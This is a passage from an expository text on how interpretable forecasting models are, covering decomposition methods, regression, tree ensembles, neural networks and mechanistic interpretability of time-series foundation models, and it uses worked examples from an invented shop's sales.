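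A manager can check that a trend of 120 and a season of 25 add up to 145, but has no practical way to check the 120. The 120 also depends on settings. The R program has no default for how many years of January values to smooth together, so the user has to choose. With a short span, the seasonal pattern can change from year to year, while the longest setting makes it the same every year and leaves any real change in the pattern in the trend or the remainder. Sun and colleagues criticise decomposition methods for leaving such choices to manual settings. STL also returns the three components only for the dates in the data, so a forecaster needs another method to extend them into the future.

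Prophet, which Taylor and Letham developed at Facebook, does produce forecasts. Its formula is

forecast = trend + season + holiday effects

The trend is usually a line whose slope can change on certain dates. For example, a shop's sales might grow by 2 a day until 1 March and by 0.5 a day after that. An analyst can enter the dates of known events, such as product launches, or let Prophet choose from a long list of candidates, often one per month. Prophet favours small changes of slope to keep the line fairly simple. It also offers a curve with a ceiling for growth that must level off, and the analyst can set the ceiling from knowledge of the market's size.

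Taylor and Letham base their equation on a decomposable model by Harvey and Peters, so Prophet is related to Harvey's structural models. But they describe their approach as curve fitting, which doesn't explicitly model how each observation depends on earlier ones. They give up some statistical advantages in exchange for speed, flexibility and parameters that analysts can adjust.

*Facebook's Prophet uses Stan* (2017) lists the weekly and yearly seasons as separate components. The weekly season has a number for each day of the week, which anyone can read. The yearly season is a Fourier series, a sum of sine and cosine waves of different lengths, and a reader can learn little about Christmas sales from any one coefficient. People understand this component by looking at a graph of the whole curve, which works well, rather than by reading the formula.

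Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the parts that calculate a decomposition method's components may be "intricate", but they judge only the final sum. This is fair as long as the component names are accurate. Suppose a shop runs its largest promotion every December and the forecaster does not include promotions as a feature. Prophet will then count the extra sales as part of the yearly seasonal component, and its December forecast will still include them if the shop cancels the promotion.

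### A coefficient is not automatically an effect

Even a correct, stable coefficient with a clear name may not give the effect of an action. Suppose a shop sells 100 on an ordinary day, a payday adds 30 and a promotion adds 40. The manager runs promotions on every payday and on no other day, and the records do not mention paydays. A regression on promotions returns

forecast = 100 + 70 × promotion

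The formula is as readable as any in this category, and its forecasts are exactly right as long as the manager keeps the same habit. If the manager reads the 70 as the effect of a promotion and runs one on an ordinary day, the shop will sell 140, not the expected 170. More data of the same kind would not separate the two influences, because they always occur together.

*Multivariate Models* describes a regression coefficient as the slope of the prediction, which is how much the predicted value changes when a feature rises by one. Anyone can read this number from the shop formula. A coefficient can also be a causal effect, meaning the change in actual sales if someone changes the feature, but the main case where it is safe to read it that way is a randomised experiment. If the manager tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to run a promotion, paydays would be split about equally between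 days with and without promotions, and with enough days the coefficient would be close to 40. The regression would have the same form and be no easier to read, but the manager could now use it to plan promotions.

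## Tree ensembles: readable steps, unreadable total

A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no conditions, rather than coefficients, to sort past days into groups called leaves. Its forecast for a new day is the average of the leaf that day falls into. Sun and colleagues class a small tree as fully interpretable but put random forests, XGBoost and other combinations of many trees in their middle category.

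### A single tree

To grow a tree, the training algorithm tries every way of splitting the data in two on one feature and keeps the split that leaves the smallest squared error. Take one day of each of the four kinds from the invented shop's records. Before any split, the best single forecast is the average of 140, and the squared errors add up to 5,600. The algorithm can then split on either feature:

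| First split | Forecasts | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 for every day | 5,600 |
| Weekend | 120 on weekdays, 160 at the weekend | 4,000 |
| Promotion | 110 without, 170 with | 2,000 |

The algorithm splits on promotion, then repeats the search within each of the two groups. Only the kind of day varies there, and splitting on it brings the error to zero. A manager can read the finished tree as four rules, one for each figure in the shop's sales table. The tree includes the interaction between the two features without anyone having to specify it. For a numerical feature such as temperature, the algorithm also chooses a threshold, for example "above 20 degrees".

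Trees can mislead readers too. Suppose discounts and advertising always occur together, as in an earlier example. Splitting on either gives the same groups, so the algorithm picks one and the other never appears in the tree. If it picks discounts, a manager might conclude from the rules that advertising has no effect.

Small changes in the data can also change a tree's rules substantially. The algorithm chooses the best available split at each point and never revises it, so a few unusual days can alter the first split and everything below it. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, call trees of moderate depth easy to interpret, but note that this instability often makes them less accurate than random forests and boosted trees, the two main kinds of ensemble.

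### Random forests

A random forest averages many trees that differ by design. Koster and Krüger (2024), in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, describe two sources of variety. Each tree is fitted to its own random sample of the past data, drawn with replacement, so some days appear several times and others not at all. At each split, the algorithm also considers only a random selection of the features, often a third of them or the square root of their number. Without this restriction, most trees would begin with the same strong feature and make similar mistakes. *Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest* (2023) treats the forest as an equally weighted combination of the trees' forecasts.

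Consider a forest of only two trees for the shop. The first is the full tree above. In the second, the random selection happened to include only "promotion" each time, so the tree has one split and forecasts 170 for every promoted day. For a promotion at the weekend, the forest's forecast is

(200 + 170) / 2 = 185

The same calculation gives 105 for an ordinary weekday, 155 for a promoted weekday and 115 for a weekend day without a promotion. A promotion therefore adds 50 sales on weekdays and 70 at the weekend. Neither number appears in the trees, since a promotion adds 40 on weekdays and 80 at the weekend in the first tree, and 60 on any day in the second. A manager can work out the combined effect of two trees by hand, but Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber use 500 trees.

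This small forest is less accurate than the full tree because the shop's four figures contain no chance variation. In real records, some of the 200 sales on one promoted Saturday would be due to chance, so mixing in the broader average of 170 often improves the forecast for the next promoted Saturday.

### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors the earlier ones left. Friedman (2001) set out the general method in *Greedy Function Approximation*. The final forecast is the starting value plus the contributions of all the trees.

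Suppose the shop's forecaster starts from the average of 140 and allows each tree one split. The errors, meaning actual sales minus the forecast, average −30 on days without a promotion and +30 on promoted days, so the first tree splits on promotion. The forecaster multiplies each correction by a fraction, the learning rate, to leave room for later trees. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first tree lowers the forecast by 15 on days without a promotion and raises it by 15 on promoted days. Splitting on the weekend now removes more of the remaining error, which averages −20 on weekdays and +20 at the weekend, so the second tree subtracts 10 on weekdays and adds 10 at the weekend.

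| Kind of day | Actual sales | Start | After the promotion tree | After the weekend tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, no promotion | 100 | 140 | 125 | 115 |
| Weekday, promotion | 140 | 140 | 155 | 145 |
| Weekend, no promotion | 120 | 140 | 125 | 135 |
| Weekend, promotion | 200 | 140 | 155 | 165 |

The steps are simple, but a tree in this sequence is harder to interpret on its own than a tree in a random forest. Each tree in a random forest forecasts sales, so a manager could print one and compare it with experience. A boosted tree forecasts the error left by the steps before it. The second tree contributed 10, which is half of the error that remained after half of an earlier correction was applied. With a learning rate of 1, the same tree would have contributed 20.

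Much boosting software refines this procedure. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) adds a penalty for every leaf and another for large leaf values. The first rules out splits that improve the fit only slightly. In the paper's formula, with the second penalty switched off, the promotion split scores 1,800 in the first tree and the weekend split 800, so a penalty of 1,000 per extra leaf would allow only the promotion split. The second penalty shrinks the corrections. The two promoted days have errors of 0 and 60, which average 30. With a penalty of 2, XGBoost would divide the total of 60 by 4 instead of 2 and correct by 15, before applying the learning rate.

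XGBoost also handles missing values. If a day's temperature is missing, each split on temperature sends that day down a default branch, which the algorithm chose during training because it gave the better fit. A branch labelled "above 20 degrees" therefore means "above 20 degrees or unknown" at some splits but not at others.

LightGBM mainly makes training faster. In *LightGBM*, Ke, Meng and colleagues group the values of each feature into bins, so the algorithm has fewer thresholds to try. The algorithm also concentrates on cases with large errors. From 1,000 days, for example, it might keep the 200 with the largest errors, choose 100 of the other 800 at random, and count each of those 100 eight times to make up for the days it left out. Finally, it merges features that are rarely non-zero at the same time, such as yes-or-no indicators for different holidays. In their tests, LightGBM trained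 up to 20 times faster than conventional boosting, with almost the same accuracy. These shortcuts make the training algorithm harder to follow, but the function it produces is still a sum of trees.

### Half a million terms

People can write any tree as a sum of terms of the form "if the day is in this region, add this number". The shop's boosted function is

forecast = 140 + (15 if promotion, −15 if not) + (10 if weekend, −10 if weekday)

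Chen and Guestrin write the general case in the same way, as a sum of functions that each assign a day to a leaf and return that leaf's number. A tree ensemble therefore has a mathematical expression and passes the first test of Sun and colleagues.

It usually fails the second because of its length. An ensemble of 500 trees with 1,000 leaves each has 500,000 terms. Only 500 apply to any one day, one per tree, but finding them takes about 5,000 comparisons, ten per tree. Someone who read one term every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 174 days to read the whole function. They would still not know what a promotion does, because its effect depends on other features and is spread across hundreds of trees.

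Tree ensembles do much better on the third test, whether the algorithm has readable steps, because people can follow both the averaging in a forest and the corrections in boosting. "Partly interpretable" therefore describes them well.

Other researchers disagree about whether tree ensembles are interpretable. In *Explainable Adaptive Tree-based Model Selection for Time-Series Forecasting*, Jakobs and Saadallah (2024) call tree-based models, including random forests and boosted trees, interpretable by construction. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) report that people often treat ensembles as black boxes because nobody can trace a decision through them as they can through a single tree. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues consider the black-box label not entirely accurate when there are few features, but correct for an ordinary forest with many.

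The last view seems the most accurate. Jakobs and Saadallah use a separate attribution method to explain their trees' forecasts, which they would hardly need if people could read the ensembles directly. But it isn't useful to call an ensemble of three small trees a black box, and a few kinds of large ensemble are readable too.

### Replacing the ensemble with one tree

A single small tree is readable, so an obvious remedy is to convert the whole ensemble into one. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) traces this idea to Breiman and Shang, who in 1996 used an ensemble to generate new data and trained one tree on it. That tree was nearly as accurate as the ensemble but could give different answers. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer instead look for the smallest tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble for every possible input.

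A single tree can always reproduce a tree ensemble exactly, but it can be very large. The shop's two boosted trees have two leaves each. A single tree that reproduces them needs four leaves, with the values 115, 145, 135 and 165, because each combination of the two features has its own forecast. Twenty trees that each split once, on a different yes-or-no feature, have 40 leaves in total, but the single tree that replaces them may need a leaf for each of about a million combinations.

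Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, on six datasets. These forests sorted cases into classes, such as whether a tumour is malignant, instead of forecasting numbers. The forests averaged 51 leaves in total. The single trees that exactly reproduced them averaged 567 leaves when the algorithm minimised the number of levels, and 227 when it minimised the number of leaves. With the second setting, the tree for one dataset needed 12 leaves and the tree for another needed 890.

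Sales forecasts would probably require even larger trees, because an ensemble that adds up numbers rarely gives exactly the same total in two regions, so few regions can share a leaf. A classifier has only two or three possible answers, so many neighbouring regions can share one. The search was also slow, because its running time grew exponentially with the number of features. A faster version still guarantees an exact copy, but its trees had about 20 percent more leaves than the smallest possible.

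Many of the leaves in these trees cover combinations that never occur in the training data. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every split that had no training cases on one side. The average number of leaves fell from 567 to 33, fewer than in the original forest, and accuracy on new cases hardly changed, at 80.3 percent compared with 80.4. A manager could use the smaller tree with some confidence for ordinary days. But it is no longer the same function as the ensemble, and the two may differ for exactly the combinations that the company has never tried, such as a new kind of promotion.

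### One curve per feature

The ensemble of 20 one-split trees is very easy to read as a list, though nearly unreadable when written as a single tree. Each tree adds one number if its condition holds and another if it does not, regardless of the other features. A reader can therefore add up all the trees that use the same feature.

Suppose four trees in an ensemble split on temperature. One adds 6 sales above 15 degrees, another adds 3 above 15, a third adds 4 above 20, and the last subtracts 8 above 32. Together they form a staircase: compared with days below 15 degrees, they add 9 sales from 15 to 20 degrees, 13 from 20 to 32, and 5 above 32. An ensemble of 4,000 one-split trees on twenty features reduces to twenty such staircases, each of which a manager can view as a graph.

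By the tests of Sun and colleagues, this ensemble should count as fully interpretable, even if XGBoost produced it, because it has a simple expression once someone collects the terms. The number of trees barely affects how readable it is. Friedman's description of boosted regression trees as "interpretable procedures" fits this special case much better than the large ensembles that forecasters often use.

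However, one-split trees can't represent interactions. If the shop's forecaster keeps adding these trees, the four forecasts approach 90, 150, 130 and 190, which are the forecasts of the linear regression without an interaction term. The ensemble would therefore mislead a manager about promotions in the same way. Trees with two levels of splits can get all four figures right, but a reader then needs a table or surface for each pair of features that interact.

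### A weighted average of past days

There is also a way to read forests that ignores the features. The two-tree forest forecast 185 for a promotion at the weekend. The first tree based its forecast entirely on the past promoted weekend day, with 200 sales. The second gave half the weight to that day and half to the promoted weekday, with 140 sales. Averaging these weights gives

forecast = 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 140 = 185

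This works for any forest. Within one tree, the past days in the same leaf as the new day share the weight equally, and all other days get zero. The forest's weights are the averages over its trees, so they are never negative and add up to one. A manager can read them as a measure of how closely each past day resembles the new day.

The list of past cases can be long, but Koster and Krüger found that a few often carry much of the weight. One of their forests predicted a salary of 84,705 euros for a 47-year-old man who lived alone and worked full-time in finance in Germany. It gave some weight to 171 past cases, and the five largest weights made up 47 percent of the total. When Koster and Krüger dropped the other 166 cases and scaled up the remaining weights, the prediction was 84,184 euros. The man earned 83,279 euros.

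Anyone can inspect five cases. All five were men in their forties in the same line of work, with salaries from 51,608 to 100,433 euros, and three of them were the same man in earlier years. Over 18 other datasets, keeping 20 cases gave about the same typical accuracy as the full forest, but keeping only three or five could be noticeably less accurate. The shortened list is a new function that approximates the forest, so getting the forest's exact forecast still requires the full list.

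Goulet Coulombe and colleagues apply this reading to forecasts of the American economy, where it is especially useful. Economists often have well over a hundred features that move together, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that it is then nearly meaningless to ask for the effect of one while holding the others fixed. But the past data cover fewer than 250 quarters, and economists know what happened in most of them.

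For example, all their machine-learning models forecast too little inflation for the third quarter of 2020, just after the first shock of the pandemic. The weights show that this happened because the models relied heavily on the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when inflation had dropped sharply. In the random forest, the top 5 percent of past quarters, roughly a dozen, carried 51 percent of the weight. An economist who saw those weights in 2020 could have asked whether the comparison was a good one. For the first quarter of 2021, the top 5 percent carried only 15 percent of the forest's weight, and its forecast was close to the average of the whole period since 1961. The economist would have seen from these weights that the forest was not relying on any close precedent.

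Boosted trees have such weights as well, although the calculation is more complicated because later trees work with errors instead of outcomes. So do linear regressions. For a promotion at the weekend, the shop's functions use the four past days as follows:

| Function | Weekday (100) | Promoted weekday (140) | Weekend (120) | Promoted weekend (200) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 200 |
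| Two-tree forest | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 185 |
| Two boosted trees | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 165 |
| Regression without interaction | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 190 |

The regression subtracts a quarter of the least similar day's sales because it assumes that if features push sales down on one kind of day, the opposite features push them up equally on another. With more features, these negative weights can become very large. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested one regression that used past inflation and a few blends of other series. For the third quarter of 2020, its negative weights added up to −18.78, so its positive weights added up to about 19.78. Nobody could read that forecast as a comparison with similar periods, although the regression has far fewer terms than a forest. The forest is easier to understand through its past cases and the regression through its coefficients, so the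 order of the categories depends partly on which of these a person wants to use.

The weighted average only partly justifies the middle category. It works poorly when the data contain millions of past cases that nobody remembers individually, as in a large retailer's records. It shows which past days resemble next Saturday, but not what a promotion adds to sales. It also doesn't separate tree ensembles from black boxes, because Goulet Coulombe and colleagues calculate similar weights for neural networks and reproduce the networks' forecasts with more than 99 percent accuracy.

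### Flat lines beyond the data

All these trees and ensembles give a constant forecast within each region, as *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) points out for decisions based on forests. The outermost regions have no outer edge, so once a feature passes the last threshold in the ensemble, moving it further does not change the forecast.

Suppose the shop has tried discounts of 10, 20 and 30 percent and sold 120, 140 and 160 units. A tree with a leaf for each discount forecasts 160 for a discount of 30 percent, and also for 50 or 70 percent. A linear regression on the same data returns

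forecast = 100 + 2 × discount

and forecasts 200 for a discount of 50 percent. The regression may be wrong as well, since the shop has no evidence about such large discounts. But a manager can see in its formula that it assumes a steady effect, while the corresponding assumption in a large ensemble is hard to notice. A manager who compared forecasts for discounts of 30 and 50 percent might conclude that customers don't care about the difference.

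Growth causes the same problem. If a feature counts the days since the shop opened, every future day has a higher value than any day in the training data, and the trees treat it like the most recent days. A forest also can't forecast sales above the highest past figure, because each forecast is an average of past figures with no negative weights. Boosted trees can exceed the past maximum a little, but their forecasts also stay flat once the inputs leave the range of the data. Forecasters often avoid the problem by training the trees on changes in sales, as ARIMA does with differencing, and adding the predicted change to the latest figure.

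Even within the range of the data, a tree needs many steps to approximate a straight line. If sales rise steadily from 100 to 200 as a feature increases, a tree needs ten steps to stay within 5 of the line and fifty to stay within 1, while a regression needs one coefficient. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) argues that this wastes data in economic forecasting, where records are short and many relationships are roughly linear. It reports that economists often feed many features into a random forest, then find that a regression on the last four values forecasts better.

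His method lets boosting use straight lines as well as trees. At each step, the algorithm fits a small tree and a straight line in one feature to the remaining errors. It tests both on data held back at that step and adds only the better one. The final forecast is exactly the sum of a linear part and a tree part, so a reader can see how much comes from each. For American unemployment one quarter ahead between 2007 and 2019, the method's typical error was 33 percent below that of a simple regression on past values, compared with 14 percent for LightGBM alone. Much of the improvement came from the linear part, in which past unemployment and new claims for unemployment benefit were important.

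The linear part is much easier to read than hundreds of trees. However, Goulet Coulombe warns that the split between the two is only indicative, since some trees may still be approximating straight lines. The linear part can also be wrong when it extrapolates beyond familiar conditions. After the interest-rate rises of 2022, the linear terms for some industrial series pointed to a recession that did not happen and made several forecasts worse.

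## Neural networks: a formula without readable parts

Like a tree ensemble, a neural network combines many small calculations, but these are weighted sums instead of yes-or-no conditions. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and then applies a simple nonlinear operation. The most common operation is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

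ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A network with three units reproduces the invented shop's sales exactly. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' claim that networks have no closed-form expression.

### A network small enough to read

The network is

forecast = 100 + 40 × ReLU(promotion) + 20 × ReLU(weekend) + 40 × ReLU(promotion + weekend − 1)

Engineers call the calculation from inputs to forecast a forward pass. The shop needs only four of them:

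| Kind of day | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, no promotion | 0 | 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 100 |
| Weekday, promotion | 1 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 140 |
| Weekend, no promotion | 0 | 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 120 |
| Weekend, promotion | 1 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 200 |

The third unit gives 1 only when a promotion runs at the weekend, so its weight of 40 is the interaction from the shop formula. A manager can read this network about as easily as the regression. Without the ReLU operations, the network would be a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is just another weighted sum, so it could do no better than the regression with no interaction term.

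Larger networks arrange their units in layers. In a feed-forward network, the first layer takes the features as inputs, the second layer takes the first layer's outputs, and so on until the last layer gives the forecast. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, write the calculation as one rule that a computer applies once per layer:

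outputs of a layer = ReLU(weights × outputs of the previous layer + constants)

A forecasting network usually has no ReLU in the last layer. Whatever the network's size, anyone with the weights can substitute each layer into the next and get a single finite formula made of additions, multiplications and maximums.

### Millions of straight pieces

Each ReLU unit is either off, when its weighted sum is negative, or on, when it passes the sum through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the forecast follows an ordinary linear formula. Suppose the shop's promotion feature now measures the size of the discount, from 0 for none to 1 for the largest. On weekdays the third unit is off, and the network reduces to

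forecast = 100 + 40 × promotion

At weekends the third unit is on for any discount, which gives

forecast = 120 + 80 × promotion

The manager could use these two formulas without ever seeing a ReLU.

A network of ordinary size has far too many such formulas to read. With ten features and a single layer of 32 units, it can have up to 107,594,213 regions, each with its own ten coefficients and constant. A computer can print the exact formula for one day almost instantly. But that formula no longer applies once a change in the inputs switches a unit on or off, so a manager can't safely use Saturday's formula for Tuesday, or for a much larger discount on the same Saturday.

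Tree ensembles are similar, except that their forecasts are flat within each region instead of sloping. It would be more accurate for Sun and colleagues to say that networks have an expression that people usually can't understand. If "closed form" meant a short formula, an ensemble with 500,000 terms would fail their first test too, and that test would only repeat the second, which asks whether the expression is simple.

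### Training steps and nameless units

Sun and colleagues also hold that a network's algorithm has no interpretable steps. Most networks get their parameters from gradient descent, which changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to that parameter's effect on the error, and repeats this many times.

Suppose the shop's network is correct except that its last weight is 30 instead of 40. It forecasts 190 for a weekend promotion, which is 10 too few. To keep the arithmetic short, let only the constant and the three outer weights change. Raising any of the four by 1 would raise this forecast by 1, so gradient descent raises them all equally. With a step size of 0.1, each goes up by 2 and the forecast becomes 198. But this also raises the forecast for an ordinary weekday from 100, which was correct, to 102. Updates from other days will gradually correct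 this.

Anyone who can follow least squares can follow this rule. But unlike a tree's split on "promotion", this step spread the correction over four parameters when only one was wrong. Readers can follow every step of gradient descent without learning what any unit stands for.

Training can also arrive at different weights for the same function. For example, this network gives the same four forecasts as the first:

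forecast = 60 + 80 × ReLU(promotion) + 60 × ReLU(weekend) + 40 × ReLU(1 − promotion − weekend)

The second network's third unit is on only for an ordinary weekday, whereas the first network's is on only for a promotion at the weekend. The weight on promotions is 80 instead of 40. Neither network is wrong, and no sales record could show which of them describes the shop's customers better. Listing the units in another order also changes the weights without changing the forecasts, as does multiplying a unit's input weights by ten and dividing its output weight by ten. So an analyst's account of what every unit does may no longer hold after the company retrains the network on the same data.

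### From past sales to a forecast

A feed-forward network can forecast a series by taking a fixed number of past values, such as the last 28 days of sales, as its features. A recurrent network goes through the series one day at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates each day:

new state = function of (old state, latest sales)

Simple exponential smoothing and recurrent networks both update a stored state with each day's sales. In simple exponential smoothing, the state is just the current forecast, and the latest sales get a fixed weight, such as 30 percent. A recurrent network's state may have hundreds of numbers, none of which has to correspond to a level, trend or season. In the long short-term memory network, a popular type of recurrent network, calculations called gates set how much of each number to keep, so the equivalent of the 30 percent weight changes from day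 to day. This network also has a formula, but for a year of daily sales the formula nests the same update 365 times.

Transformers work on the whole stretch of data at once. They cut a series into tokens, often patches of consecutive values, and turn each token into a list of hidden numbers. An attention step then mixes information between tokens. For each token, it scores the relevance of the others, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average. If three past patches have scores of 2, 1 and 0, attention raises e (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the transformer repeats both steps in every layer.

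Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, compare attention to kernel regression, which averages past cases, weighting them by their similarity to the present one. A random forest also averages past cases, but a manager can look up the sales figures it averages, whereas attention averages hidden numbers produced by earlier calculations.

Developers train many recent forecasting transformers once on a huge collection of series, and users then apply them to new series without fitting anything. These pretrained models are called time-series foundation models. Google trained the first version of its TimesFM on 100 billion time points, according to *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026). *Decouple to Reuse* (2026) describes the later TimesFM 2.5, which has 200 million parameters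 and forecasts one patch after another. Amazon's original Chronos sorts values into 4,096 bins and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. Its successor, Chronos-2, works on patches and, according to *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), alternates between attention over time and attention over groups of series.

Some of these models are relatively small, and some are not transformers. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the Moirai models have between 14 million and 311 million parameters, and it also covers pretrained recurrent networks. IBM's TTM has about one million parameters and uses simple feed-forward layers instead of attention.

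Attention uses only exponentials, multiplication, addition and division, which normally count as standard operations, so even TimesFM 2.5 has a closed-form expression. Printed at 5,000 numbers a page, its parameters alone would fill 40,000 pages. The original Chronos comes closest to lacking a closed form, because its formula gives a probability for each bin and the program then draws random values from these probabilities to build possible futures. The same sales history can therefore produce slightly different forecasts on two runs.

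### Opacity as a state of knowledge

Many interpretability researchers would agree with all this but still object to calling networks black boxes as if that were permanent. They have a good case, because engineers who hold a network's weights have its complete formula. They can run it on any input, record every hidden number, change one of them, and repeat the experiment exactly, whereas an economist can't rerun 2008 with a different interest rate. On this view, a network is opaque because nobody has yet worked out what its parts do, much as a long undocumented program is opaque to a new programmer. Research could make the network readable without changing its weights.

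Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires such an explanation to identify particular parts and how they combine, predict the network's behaviour on new examples, and be testable by changing those parts. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the usual procedure is to divide the network into pieces, describe what each piece seems to do, and check the description by experiment.

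We can also learn a lot about a forecaster without looking inside it. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 forecast artificial series with known properties. Both models smoothed out random noise, and TimesFM 2.5 consistently underestimated drift (steady growth or decline). A retailer with fast-growing products would want to know this. But such experiments don't show which part of the model causes the problem or whether it will occur with other kinds of data.

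Forecasting networks are in one way harder to study than language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the tokens of a time series have no ready human meanings. A researcher who finds that part of a language model responds to the word "Paris" can make a good first guess about what that part does. It is harder to make such a guess from a patch of 16 sales figures, so researchers usually begin with properties they can calculate, such as trend, seasonality and volatility.

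### Finding a property inside a network

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small regression trained to predict a property of the series from a network's hidden numbers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, used probes on five forecasting networks and eight datasets. In PatchTST, a transformer that works on patches of 16 values, a probe identified whether a patch was rising with at least 94.9 percent accuracy before the first layer had processed it. For three other properties, including volatility, accuracy at that point was 28 to 55 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the first layer raised it by 26.7 percentage points on average.

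A small example shows why volatility needs a nonlinear step. Take three two-day patches with sales of (90, 110), (110, 90) and (100, 100). Any weighted sum gives the steady patch exactly the average of its values for the other two, so it cannot score both volatile patches above the steady one. Two ReLU units can:

ReLU(second day − first day) + ReLU(first day − second day)

Kim and Kim found that PatchTST's feed-forward parts contributed most, with an average gain 3.2 times that of attention. A version trained without attention made forecasts almost as accurate as the original's. In iTransformer, which turns each whole series into one token, attention contributed more. An analyst who has learned what attention does in one forecaster therefore can't assume that it does the same in another.

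Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) tested this on Toto, a pretrained model from the software company Datadog for forecasting measurements from computer systems. Their probe scored 0.766 (where 1 is perfect) at telling short from medium sampling intervals, compared with 0.633 for the best model they trained on the raw data. For the number of series in the input, the probe scored 0.471 and the best raw-data model scored 0.961.

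They then blended hidden numbers from series that were about to burst into those of calm series. The probe's reading moved towards "burst", as intended, but the forecasts were no more likely to become bursty than when the hidden numbers came from a randomly chosen series. A similar experiment on MOMENT, another pretrained model, also moved the probe without consistently improving the forecasts. Someone who relied on the probe alone would probably have thought they had found the part of Toto that predicts bursts.

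Experiments with simpler patterns have been more successful. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) generated artificial series and recorded the hidden numbers that Chronos and MOMENT computed for them. They subtracted the typical hidden numbers for constant series from those for wavy ones. Adding this difference to the hidden numbers for a new constant series made the output wavy. The same method could add a rising trend, or a trend and waves together. They had to change all the tokens, since changing one was not enough.

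This is good evidence that changing the hidden numbers in a particular direction can produce a trend or a season. It is much less clear whether the models forecast trends in real sales the same way, because the team started from perfectly flat series and showed the effect mainly in example graphs. The team also couldn't find where the models distinguish large waves from small ones, possibly because many of these models rescale their inputs first.

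### Thousands of internal features

Probes can only find properties that a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers use to look for patterns without specifying them in advance. It represents the hidden numbers as a combination of a few active patterns from a large set. Researchers call these patterns "features", as they do the network's inputs, so "internal features" is a clearer name.

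Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders at six points in the largest version of the original Chronos (710 million parameters). To label the internal features, Mishra compared their activity with artificial series that had a known trend, season or sudden change of level. In the middle of the encoder, the half of Chronos that processes past values, 1,024 of 8,192 features matched upward jumps and 45 matched seasons. Near the end of the encoder, 1,439 matched seasons.

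Mishra then deleted internal features one at a time and measured the forecasts on ETT, a standard set of records from electrical transformers. All 392 deletions made the forecasts worse. Mishra concludes that every internal feature matters, but that may be too strong. In the largest test, of 200 internal features near the end of the encoder, the damage was almost the same each time, with a median of 2.37 and a maximum of 2.44. 200 different patterns are unlikely to be equally important. Each test also replaced the hidden numbers with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which might have caused most of the damage whichever feature was missing. Deleting 64 internal features together at the same point in the encoder reduced the forecast error from 3.62 to 2.73.

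The results from the middle of the encoder are harder to explain this way. One deletion there increased the error by 38.61, about 30 times the median effect. Deleting 64 internal features together raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32. So Chronos probably does depend heavily on a few internal features in the middle, at least for the ETT data. The labels suggest that detecting sudden changes is part of what this stage does.

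Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, found nothing comparable in a small, single-layer PatchTST. Yıldırım tested whether the network represents more patterns than it has hidden numbers, which is called superposition and is common in language models. If it did, a larger autoencoder should uncover patterns that a smaller one misses and reproduce the forecasts better. Making the autoencoder eight times larger changed the forecast error by only 0.214 percent on average. Multiplying the ten most active internal features by five moved the forecasts by about 0.03, on data scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

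Yıldırım concludes that forecasting the standard datasets requires few internal patterns, which would also explain why simple linear forecasters do well on them. But the autoencoders may have missed the patterns that matter. Kim and Kim point out that switching off the whole feed-forward part increased the errors in most of Yıldırım's settings. That part is useful, even though none of the internal features Yıldırım changed had much influence.

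In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) had more success with an autoencoder designed for time series, which separates patterns shared by several series from patterns specific to one. Two of the shared internal features they found in PatchTST became more active on steeper patches, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72, and two series-specific features followed volatility with a correlation of 0.60. Deleting selected shared features moved the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as far as deleting others that were active about equally often. For series-specific features, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the other two. Liu and Xie chose these four features for their high correlations, so a typical internal feature is probably harder to name.

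### How much remains unexplained

The clearest mechanism found so far is copying. Pretrained forecasters often repeat long stretches of their input, and Bao and colleagues traced this in Chronos to particular attention heads, the separate attention calculations within a layer. Removing a single head that put nearly all its weight on a few past points could break the copying, while removing heads that spread their weight widely left it intact. Most managers would understand this mechanism, in which the model finds an earlier stretch that resembles the latest one and repeats what came next.

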